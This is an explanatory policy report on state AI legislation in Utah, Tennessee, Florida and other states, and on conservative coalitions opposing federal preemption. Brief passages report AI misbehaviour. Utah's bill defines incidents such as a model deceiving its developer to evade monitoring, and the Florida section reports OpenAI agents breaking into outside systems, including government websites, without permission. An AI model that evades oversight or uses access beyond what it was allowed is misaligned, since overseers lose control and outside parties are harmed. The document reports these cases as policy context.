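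Such a lawsuit seemed politically unlikely. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS (2025), attacking child protection laws would be a terrible idea for the administration because child safety is "already a sacrosanct topic". But that status protects a law only as long as officials agree that the law concerns child safety.

The exemption was a late addition that was missing from the draft circulated in November, according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). Between that draft and the final order, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups sent Trump their letter opposing the draft. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that populists also pitched two drafts of their own to the White House that week, without success. The timing suggests that conservative objections had some effect on the proposal to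 Congress, but not on enforcement.

Sacks described the exemption more broadly than the order does. At the signing ceremony he said the order gave the administration tools to push back on the most onerous state rules, then added, "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that". He was talking about enforcement, for which the order has no exemption. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York. A Republican legislator could reasonably have concluded from this that the administration would not challenge red states.

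Sacks had been more careful before the signing. In a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, he wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable state laws", such as those requiring online platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material. The same phrase had caused problems in the deal between Blackburn and Cruz, and here too it might have excluded even a simple chatbot law from the promise.

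Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, spoke to governors' offices around the time of the signing. In the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, he writes that Sacks seemed to be deliberately spreading "misinformation" about the exemption, particularly to Republican governors. This is a second-hand account by a critic, and Mock doesn't quote anyone from those offices. Still, the private statements he attributes to Sacks are close to what Sacks said in the Oval Office.

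The exemption reassured some Republicans. Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of Utah's Senate, said it "seriously decreases my concerns" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). He thought Trump had in mind states such as California that wanted to regulate AI models themselves, and that Utah could keep regulating how AI products treat consumers. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, called the order "overreaching" and said only Congress should set a national standard.

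### What HB 286 required

Fiefia worked as a salesperson at Google and rose to manage a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told Riccardi (2026), in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, that he came away believing large technology companies cared about their "bottom line" and not about doing right by people. He introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session, and Michael McKell, another Republican, sponsored it in the Senate.

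The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), as Fiefia proposed it on 28 January, placed most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Each would have to write and publish a public safety plan, and most would also need a child protection plan.

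| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Every large frontier developer | Those that run a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use |
| Harm in question | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress of a minor |
| How it might happen | A model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control | A chatbot behaves towards a minor in a way that would be intentional or reckless harm if a person did it |
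| What to publish before release | Summary of the risk assessment for a new frontier model | Summary of the risk assessment for a new model in the chatbot |

A company would describe in each plan how it assesses these risks, reduces them and uses outside evaluators. It would then have to follow the plan. The state would not judge the quality of the plans, so a company could comply with a weak one and suffer only bad publicity. Fiefia told a House committee that he was asking companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and to explain how they would keep the public safe.

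Companies would also have to report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office within 15 days. These would include a chatbot seriously harming a child, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. If an incident involving catastrophic risk put lives in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. Every three months, companies would send the AI policy office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they were using internally.

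The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Families could not sue under the bill, but employees could if a company punished them for telling the state about a serious danger to the public or to a child. A court could reinstate them and award twice their lost pay. Large developers would also need an internal channel for anonymous reports.

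Much of HB 286 came from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article critical of Sacks, finds that Utah's main addition was the child protection plan. That plan had the same form as the bill's plan for catastrophes, and the bill used a single term, "covered risk", for both dangers. The ban on misleading statements and the civil penalties applied to both.

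HB 286 is therefore best understood as a frontier safety bill that its sponsor extended to children. It contained none of the usual rules on age checks, crisis referrals or reminders that a chatbot is not human. It would have changed little directly for a lonely 15-year-old who used a chatbot every night, although the company would have had to tell the public how it handled child users.

Fiefia nevertheless argued for the bill mainly by citing harm to children. In the House debate he told the story of Adam Raine and said that OpenAI had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The allegation about safety protocols is closely relevant to HB 286, which would have made it unlawful for a company to depart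 from its published safety plan.

### The memo and the end of the bill

A House committee approved the bill unanimously in late January. White House officials then urged Fiefia several times over two weeks not to move it forward, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They suggested no changes, and one reportedly said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state governments, sent a one-sentence memo to Cullimore, who had expected the administration to leave Utah alone. In *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no legal or practical reason.

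Utah Republicans responded in different ways. Governor Cox said a week later that regulation should be left to the states. He accepted that companies might need freedom to develop models in competition with China, but said he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) also quotes Fiefia, who treated the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". Cox's remark defended a state's right to regulate chatbots for children, which the White House said it had never disputed, but did little to defend the half of HB 286 that does not concern children.

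House Speaker Mike Schultz was more sympathetic to Washington, telling reporters that he understood the administration's concerns and that the House would keep studying the bill (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that HB 286 was "the bare minimum". Supporters also put up billboards telling Sacks to stay away from the state's bills (Axios, *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*, 2026).

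In a Deseret News (2026) opinion piece, the Institute for Family Studies argued that with the memo the White House had "reneged on its compromise" with conservatives, and that the first state to face serious pressure was reliably Republican Utah, not Colorado or California. To defend both halves of the bill, the piece cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine and Sacks's own acknowledgement of "a nonzero risk" that AI could become a superintelligence beyond human control.

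More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March. The law firm Mintz's briefing *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) quotes them as "deeply concerned by the work of officials seeking to pressure lawmakers" into dropping such bills. They cited the order's exemption to support their position and described bills on "transparency, youth safeguards, and other AI risks" as a targeted response to real concerns, though the order exempts only the bills on youth safeguards.

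By then HB 286 had little chance. Casey Snider, the House majority leader, had moved to "circle" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside on the floor, and the session ended on 6 March without a final House vote.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that backed the bill, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. But KUER reported that the bill had stalled at the beginning of February, before the memo. The White House was already calling Fiefia at about that time, so federal pressure may explain the earlier delay too.

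White House pressure probably killed HB 286, but the bill could have failed in the Senate without it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Utah's legislature passed none of the AI bills it debated that session. Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots also failed, even though the House had approved it, Schultz had publicly supported it, and there is no sign that the White House opposed it.

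### The administration's reasons

The White House never publicly explained its objections to HB 286, so they can only be inferred from its general arguments against state laws. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that innovators need "certainty about the way that they can develop their products" and that only Congress can provide it. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying he wants one national framework to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In the order, Trump repeats the arguments about foreign competition and start-ups that the moratorium's supporters had made.

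Sacks also made a constitutional argument. In a post quoted by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025), he wrote that a model "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced [run] in state C" and delivered over the internet is plainly interstate commerce, and therefore a matter for the federal government.

This argument is stronger against HB 286 than against an ordinary chatbot law. A company can send hourly reminders to minors in one state only, but it normally releases a frontier model to the whole country at once, so a Utah rule about what to publish before release would affect the release everywhere. That effect does not necessarily make the rule unconstitutional. The Institute for Law & AI found the November draft's commerce argument meritless against the laws the draft named.

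The other reasons apply less well to HB 286. Its $500 million revenue threshold excludes small start-ups. Model Republic points out that Fiefia followed California's model closely and let Utah officials accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules. It adds that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's frontier law closer to California's. These points are fair, but even with fifty nearly identical state laws, a company would have to notify fifty offices after an incident, and Utah's child protection plan was new.

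McKell said the White House had raised national security without explaining how the bill threatened it. Schultz worried about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's text gives little support to that worry, because it placed duties only on companies, excluded the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact information to protect national security. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies replied that Sacks had himself pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano thought far more dangerous. The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether HB 286 was itself risky.

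Daniel McCay, a state senator whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary, made the most specific criticism from a Utah Republican. He told Riccardi that HB 286 went beyond child safety, since it covered whistleblowers and public disclosure of risks, and that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". He was right about the scope, but his prediction is harder to accept because the bill's duties did not depend on where a company had its offices.

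### Tennessee, Nebraska and Missouri

PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that White House officials lobbied in at least six Republican-led states, including Utah and Louisiana. In Tennessee and Nebraska, the officials accepted narrower bills.

Ken Yager, a Republican senator in Tennessee, sponsored a bill much like Fiefia's, with public safety plans for frontier developers and child safety plans for chatbots. In March he told a committee that the bill was dear to his heart because "it protects children". On 7 April he told another committee that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House". He said the amended bill would no longer regulate a company just for being a frontier developer and would cover "only chatbots". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Tanya Storer's bill on AI risk management in Nebraska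 went through a similar change.

Accounts of the Tennessee amendments differ. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a bill that still required plans for catastrophic risks, though under a narrower definition. Yager's description of the final amendment is probably more accurate, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* also found that the amendment removed the frontier rules.

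In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola's bill would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused, and banned harmful deepfake videos. Two fellow Republicans held it up because they feared their rural constituents would lose broadband funding. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, puts the funding at almost $90 million, while MultiState puts it at $900 million. Nicola then phoned Alex Meyer, who runs the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs. According to Nicola, Meyer called the bill overly broad, thought some of its penalties "a bit steep" and worried about strict limits on developers. Nicola was soon on his eleventh draft of the bill.

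MultiState concludes that the administration was blocking California-style rules on frontier models while letting states regulate companion chatbots. The Tennessee and Nebraska bills fit that description, and so does the distinction Cullimore drew in December between AI models and their uses. Missouri's bill fits less well because it covered liability for AI of any kind. The administration seems to have objected to broad duties on developers in general, with frontier rules as the main example.

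A line drawn there is consistent with an unnamed White House official's statement to NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. The official did not comment specifically on the Utah memo, which is the hardest case to reconcile with that claim. The White House could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection plan in HB 286 and drop the rest, as Yager later did. According to Axios' source, it offered him no such choice. The administration may have changed its approach after the protests over Utah, or after it published its own proposal for Congress in March. It may also have disliked Utah's child protection plan, which would have applied to the same large developers and made them publish risk assessments before releasing a model in a chatbot.

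## Florida's AI bill of rights and its case against OpenAI

Governor DeSantis asked Florida's legislature for an "AI bill of rights" in 2026. The state Senate passed it twice, in March and April, but the House's Republican leaders let it die both times. In June, James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general and a former chief of staff to DeSantis, sued OpenAI under existing law over deaths and other harms that he attributes to ChatGPT. In September he asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards, a subject the governor's bill had not addressed.

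### What the bill would have done

WUSF's *Artificial intelligence Bill of Rights emerges in Florida Senate* (2025) reported that Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed SB 482 eleven days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The bill begins with twelve rights, including a parent's right to control a child's use of AI and everyone's right to know when they are talking to a machine. The list has little legal force, because the February committee version, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), let residents exercise these rights only under existing law. The bill's binding rules are in later sections.

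The most detailed rules concern companion chatbots. A minor would need a parent's consent to hold an account, and the parent could read every conversation, limit the hours of use and block contact with other users. The company would have to alert the parent if the child expressed a wish to harm themselves or someone else. It would also have to remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep sexual material from them. These rules would not require age verification.

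SB 482 kept the parental consent requirement that most Republican chatbot laws dropped. Its most questionable feature is parents' access to transcripts, because an abusive parent could have read what a 17-year-old told a chatbot about the abuse.

The bill defined a companion chatbot fairly narrowly, as one that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personalised dialogue. OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT does not ask such questions. The bill also exempted customer service bots, most voice assistants, school tools and chatbots that talk only about a theme park.

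The bill would have let Uthmeier's department collect up to $50,000 for each violation. The department could have chosen to give the company 45 days to fix the problem first. A minor could also have claimed up to $10,000 from a company that broke the rules knowingly or recklessly. Most Republican-led states gave families no such claim in their chatbot laws.

The rest of the bill covered several other subjects:

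- Operators of almost any bot would have to tell users every hour that they were not talking to a person.
- AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they had removed anything that identified the user.
- Businesses would need consent to use an AI-generated likeness of someone commercially.
- Public bodies could not buy AI from companies owned by or based in "countries of concern" such as China.
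- Schools would have to notify parents before giving a child an AI teaching tool, and let them opt out.

Nothing in the bill dealt with testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing catastrophes.

### Why the House stopped it

The Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March, after two unanimous committee votes. Leek opened the debate with "Come home, my sweet king", a chatbot's message to Sewell Setzer of Orlando (Russon, 2026, *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*). Both opponents were Republicans, but one of them, Erin Grall, had tried to make the bill stricter by requiring schools to get a parent's permission before using AI tools, instead of leaving parents to opt out.

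The House version never got a hearing in any of its four committees. Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican from Miami, said that the federal government should "take care of AI" and that the White House would act to protect children "at the right time". WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) also quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which objected that the bill would add compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits".

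In April Perez told a television interviewer that nothing in Trump's executive order or the proposed federal legislation directed states to produce "50 different proposals" on AI. That is true, but the exemptions Trump had set for that legislation at least partly covered the companion rules and the purchasing ban, though not the provisions on likenesses, personal data and bots used by adults. Leek could have dropped those provisions, much as Yager narrowed his bill in Tennessee, which would have made it harder for Perez to cite the White House.

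The administration contacted Perez to discourage the bill, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026). It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the House under Perez already opposed most of DeSantis's proposals. But House committees did advance a data centre bill similar to one the Senate had passed, and Trump's order exempted data centre infrastructure. White House opposition probably strengthened a decision Perez was already inclined to make.

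DeSantis called legislators back for a special session on 28 April, with AI on the agenda alongside redistricting and "medical freedom". Leek warned that anyone waiting for Congress had "better be prepared to wait a very long time", WPTV reported. The Senate president had promised an identical bill, and the Senate passed it 37 to 1 on the first day. The Florida Senate's record of this second bill, *SB 2-D* (2026), shows that it died in a House subcommittee the next day. The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) reported that the House had declined to take up any of the governor's priority bills.

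### DeSantis and Donalds

DeSantis's worries about AI go well beyond children. At a discussion in February he criticised enthusiasts who "almost relish" the thought of machines displacing people. He also described a future in which AI runs society and nobody can control it, and said, "Count me out on that." People who work on frontier risk have similar fears, but the bill he backed was about consumer protection.

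Byron Donalds, the congressman Trump endorsed to succeed DeSantis as governor, had support from the AI industry. Leading the Future, a political committee funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed $5 million to his race. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, describes this as money for a separate committee that supported Donalds, while Caputo describes it as a donation to Donalds himself.

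The money is weak evidence of Donalds's own views on chatbots. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says Leading the Future reportedly made the pledge to improve its standing with the White House. Still, the committee wants national rules and opposes state laws like New York's, and it presumably did not expect Donalds to call a special session for a bill like SB 482.

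Florida Republicans largely agreed that chatbots can harm children. Perez accepted that children needed protection but disagreed about who should provide it. Loyalties also mattered, since supporting the bill meant siding with DeSantis against Trump, and Perez was already on poor terms with DeSantis.

### The lawsuit over ChatGPT

An attorney general can enforce a state's consumer laws without waiting for a House speaker to schedule a vote. Uthmeier was already combining child safety with much larger dangers when he announced an investigation of OpenAI in April. He said no company had the right to "endanger our children, facilitate criminal activity, empower America's enemies" or threaten national security, according to Jacksonville Today (2026).

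Florida then opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Prosecutors had read the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly covered how many victims would attract national attention and when the student union was busiest. Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal in it, and Uthmeier said that a person in ChatGPT's position would face a murder charge. He also admitted that this was "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. Aiding a crime normally requires intent, so prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had that intent, which a chatbot's answers alone would not do.

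The civil case does not depend on that theory. On 1 June Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally in Highlands County, in central Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four fall under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and rest mainly on the allegation that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which lets a state seek a court order against conduct that harms public health.

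The alleged harms include the deaths of Adam Raine and of a Texas teenager who had asked ChatGPT about combining drugs, the killings at Florida State, and the murder of two University of South Florida graduate students. Uthmeier also blames ChatGPT for addiction, declining mental ability and bad legal and tax advice. Only two of the ten claims are mainly about minors. One concerns personal data from children under 13, and the other concerns OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

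Much of this evidence comes from press reports and other people's lawsuits, including one by the Raines, in which OpenAI denies responsibility. Some of the research is also weaker than the state implies. For example, the four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues does not show that heavier chatbot use causes loneliness.

OpenAI said it was "committed to getting this right", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. It then moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. Florida called the company's reasons for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous", and in September the federal court sent the case back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that a state consumer claim does not become a federal one just because it relies partly on a breach of federal law, in this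 case the rules on children's data. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of the claims.

### From harm to users to control of new models

On 28 September, less than three weeks after that ruling, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Under his request, OpenAI could keep building models if it had independent safeguards. This was narrower than the halt to ChatGPT's development that some headlines described, but it went well beyond what the state had sought in June.

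| | June complaint | September motion |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' use of ChatGPT | No specific order | Keep minors in Florida off it |
| Data from children under 13 | Only with parental consent and other protections | The same |
| Claims about safety | Stop misleading users and warn them of risks | Stop misleading users |
| Humanlike conversation | No specific order | Restrict first-person language and stop prolonging chats |
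| New models | No specific order | None without independent safeguards |

The request on minors is also stricter than SB 482, which would have let a parent consent.

The request on new models built on allegations already in the complaint. To show that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive, Florida had to describe how the company treated safety internally. The complaint alleged that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, gave the team 1 or 2 per cent and later dissolved it. It also alleged that OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, to one week to launch it before a Google product.

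The state also claimed that OpenAI's product was defectively designed. A product can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, or if the maker could have adopted a safer design. The state listed "the extinction of humanity" among the risks, citing Altman's own warnings. The safer alternatives it proposed were more testing and keeping the safety teams. The alleged defect therefore included the way OpenAI develops models, although in June the state still gave more weight to deaths and addiction, which it called more immediate.

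In September OpenAI gave Uthmeier new material by disclosing that its AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. After Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match the commitment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September.

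Uthmeier's lawyers cited a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an attack on the coding service RubyGems. They also used the promises to argue that OpenAI had in effect endorsed the injunction. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

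The case is weakest where it connects the two kinds of harm. An agent that breaks into a server and a chatbot that discusses suicide with a teenager both cast doubt on OpenAI's assurances that its products are safe, which supports an order to stop giving misleading assurances. It is less clear why a remedy for children harmed by existing models should govern how OpenAI builds the next one, unless the court accepts that inadequate testing caused the earlier harm.

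### Whether a state court could grant the request

Little legal comment on this question seems to have been published, but Florida has some arguments. The state's consumer law lets the attorney general seek injunctions, and courts interpret the law broadly. The complaint lists offering a product "without adequate safety testing" among OpenAI's unfair practices, so the state can say it is asking the court to end a practice it has already challenged.

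OpenAI could reply that a temporary order should resemble what the plaintiff might win at trial, and that Florida's complaint did not ask for limits on new models. Uthmeier could amend the complaint, but the order's geographic reach would be harder to fix. One Florida judge would be setting conditions for users in every state, so Sacks's interstate commerce argument is as relevant here as it was to Utah's HB 286.

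An injunction must also specify what the defendant has to do, so the judge would have to decide who counts as independent, what they must test and what happens if a model fails. Florida has no agency for this, whereas California passed a law in September to certify independent AI evaluators. The day after Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord with Trump that commits them to outside auditors. OpenAI can now argue that an order is unnecessary, though Florida can answer that the accord is voluntary and that the company has shown that outside review is feasible.

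Free speech is another obstacle, especially to the restrictions on first-person language, because they would directly control the chatbot's words. OpenAI has already raised the First Amendment in a separate federal lawsuit brought by the widow of a man killed at Florida State, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Florida probably has the best chance of winning its requests on children's data and misleading safety claims, which are closest to ordinary consumer law. A ban on minors using ChatGPT would be harder to win, and control over new models would be the hardest. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these requests.

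## The Alliance for a Better Future and its member groups

In most of these disputes, pro-family groups had relied on joint letters and personal contacts. On 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its proposal for a federal AI law, some of their leading figures launched a permanent organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year. The alliance campaigns mainly with stories of children whom chatbots allegedly harmed, though its programme also covers jobs, national security and human control of AI.

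### From a group chat to an organisation

In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn traces the alliance to the summer of 2025, when conservatives formed a group on the messaging app Signal to fight the moratorium. Littlejohn, who directs programmes at American Compass, says conservative AI policy was "virtually non-existent" until recently and thinks the field now has room for a couple of dozen people.

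The group met in September 2025 to plan for the next attempt at preemption and settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection". This meant that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. Until then, conservatives would seek state laws on matters such as minors' access to AI companions. The alliance is therefore open to preemption under that condition, as is Thayer, who sits on its board.

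Tim Estes, the chairman, founded AngelQ, a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children. Stricter rules could help his business, although he has campaigned for them for years. The chief executive, Janet Kelly, was Virginia's health secretary under Glenn Youngkin, a Republican governor. Littlejohn chairs the policy council.

### Nine organisations, or people from nine organisations

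The Alliance for a Better Future's launch statement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), says its policy council includes representatives from nine organisations and names five: the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Family Policy Alliance. American Compass is presumably a sixth, since Littlejohn works there.

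Heritage's membership is doubtful. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) listed it as part of the coalition. But The Daily Signal, a news site Heritage founded, corrected its report, Mitchell's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026), to say that "Heritage is not part of the Alliance."

Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, told Nguyen (2026, *Can you monitor a situation without monitors?*) that staff from these organisations had joined the alliance but the organisations themselves had not endorsed it. Heritage has a "one voice" policy that requires all employees to support whatever it endorses. After Leamer's criticism, two board members, Thayer and Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, made clear that they were acting in a personal capacity.

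Leamer has an interest in making the alliance look small, but the evidence supports him on this point. A Heritage employee can sit on the council without committing Heritage to anything, so Kelly cannot promise a senator that Heritage will back a bill. The Family Policy Alliance has made a firmer commitment. Four days after the launch, it announced to supporters a formal partnership to prepare its state affiliates for AI bills (DeRoche, 2026, *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids*). Those affiliates could be useful because state legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress.

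### Lobbying, advertising and donors

The alliance held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill within two weeks of its launch, according to *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). Kelly called the White House's proposal "an excellent start" and welcomed its support for age verification, but she wanted Congress to add KOSA and the GUARD Act to it. Many child safety advocates responded to the proposal less warmly.

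That same week, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harming young people's mental health. Kelly said the technology companies had more lobbyists but her side had leverage, and she thought the verdicts would strengthen bereaved parents who were pressing for new laws.

Public records show little about how the alliance has spent its money. congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future*, which compiles lobbying disclosures, shows that the alliance hired the firm ACG Advocacy to lobby on children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property. The page lists one filing and no reported spending.

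The alliance's launch video connects child safety with larger fears about AI. The narrator asks, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" People who work on frontier risk usually ask this question about systems that escape human oversight, but the video illustrates it with grieving families, suicide notes and online predators.

The video also uses parents' testimony to Congress, including that of Mandi Furniss, the Texas mother who had testified as Jane Doe. In a report on the launch, Mitchell said Furniss had lost her son to suicide, but Furniss had told senators that he harmed himself, not that he died.

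The alliance has not named its donors and, as a non-profit, does not have to. Some people immediately suspected that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the extreme risks of AI, was funding it, because the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, had promoted the launch online. Leamer drew attention to Tegmark's post. Kelly denied that the institute was a funder and said the alliance's supporters were "people who can't be bought by Big Tech billionaires".

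The Future of Life Institute does fund one member of the policy council, the Institute for Family Studies. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records a $550,000 grant for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", which also appears among Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants*. This does not contradict Kelly, and nothing suggests that the money reached the alliance, but it does mean a group concerned with frontier risk was paying for AI work at a leading pro-family think tank.

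### How the groups came to AI

In a December 2025 letter to Trump, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation described how they came to work on AI regulation. The signatories had filed briefs in the Supreme Court case on Texas's age checks for pornography sites, worked on state laws to protect children online and supported the Take It Down Act. The National Center began by opposing obscenity, so sexual chatbots fell within its original concern.

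Taking up AI was a larger change for the Institute for Family Studies, which mainly studies marriage, parenting and family life. The institute published the December letter with an introduction about a case from the television programme *60 Minutes*, in which a teenage girl told a Character.AI companion 55 times that she was suicidal. According to her parents, the companion never directed her to help. The institute also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the campaign against state AI laws, had invested in Character.AI.

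The institute then gained some unusual allies through its opposition to preemption. In February 2026 it signed a letter to the Senate with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute and the liberal group Common Cause. In March it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose other supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, demands that go well beyond the harm to children that first drew the institute to the subject.

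The American Principles Project has kept closer to its earlier aims. Schweppe told Mitchell that the group's support for a federal AI framework would depend partly on two measures that predate the chatbot debate, age checks on pornography sites and in app stores. He also wanted protection from chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he said. Schweppe evidently sees an AI bill partly as a way to pass children's technology laws that Congress had failed to pass on their own.

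In the Family Policy Alliance's announcement, Craig DeRoche lists "gender confusion" alongside self-harm and suicide as things AI exposes adolescents to. Many Democrats who vote for chatbot bills would reject the first item. Agreement on protecting children is strongest when a bill names specific harms, because a vaguer standard would leave the two sides to argue about what counts as a harm.

Heritage would have been the most surprising organisation to join. Its influence goes back to the Reagan administration, and free enterprise has long been central to its work. Its staff could join a campaign for new liability and federal rules as individuals, but if Heritage itself had joined, it would have had to oppose a Republican White House on regulation.

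The alliance as a whole departs from conservative habit on lawsuits and parental choice. Republicans have spent decades trying to limit lawsuits against business, but the alliance wants companies to pay when AI harms their users. It also promises to "put parents in the driver's seat" but supports the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off AI companions even if their parents approved. Hawley treats companions like pornography, but that would justify overriding parents only if companions are comparably dangerous, and research has not yet settled whether they are.

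### The case against artificial friends

Michael Toscano, who directs the family technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, objects to companion chatbots themselves, not only to the messages in the lawsuits. In a National Review article, which also appears as Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, he criticises any AI presented as better than people at something fundamentally human, such as being a friend, a therapist or a priest. He calls such products "an attack on what it means to be human beings and their social nature".

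Littlejohn applies a similar idea to children's development. He argues that companies design much of today's AI to "hack the human person for easy profit", and that young people lose the chance to form real relationships and gain real competence. He makes the same complaint about classroom software designed to hold pupils' attention rather than teach them. On this view, an AI companion could pass every suicide-prevention test and still harm a teenager, because it replaces friends who would sometimes disagree with her or be busy.

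This argument is partly moral, so it does not depend entirely on proof that AI companions cause depression or loneliness. It may persuade parents who already think a child should not have a simulated friend. But a court would want evidence of harm, and so would a legislator who did not share Toscano's view of human nature.

The argument also applies to adults. A widower who confides in a chatbot every evening has replaced human company just as a 15-year-old who does so has. Hardly any teenagers want a chatbot in place of a priest, so that concern is mainly about adults. Yet the bills that pro-family groups support mostly leave adults free to use companion chatbots. This may be because restrictions on children are much easier to defend in American politics and law.

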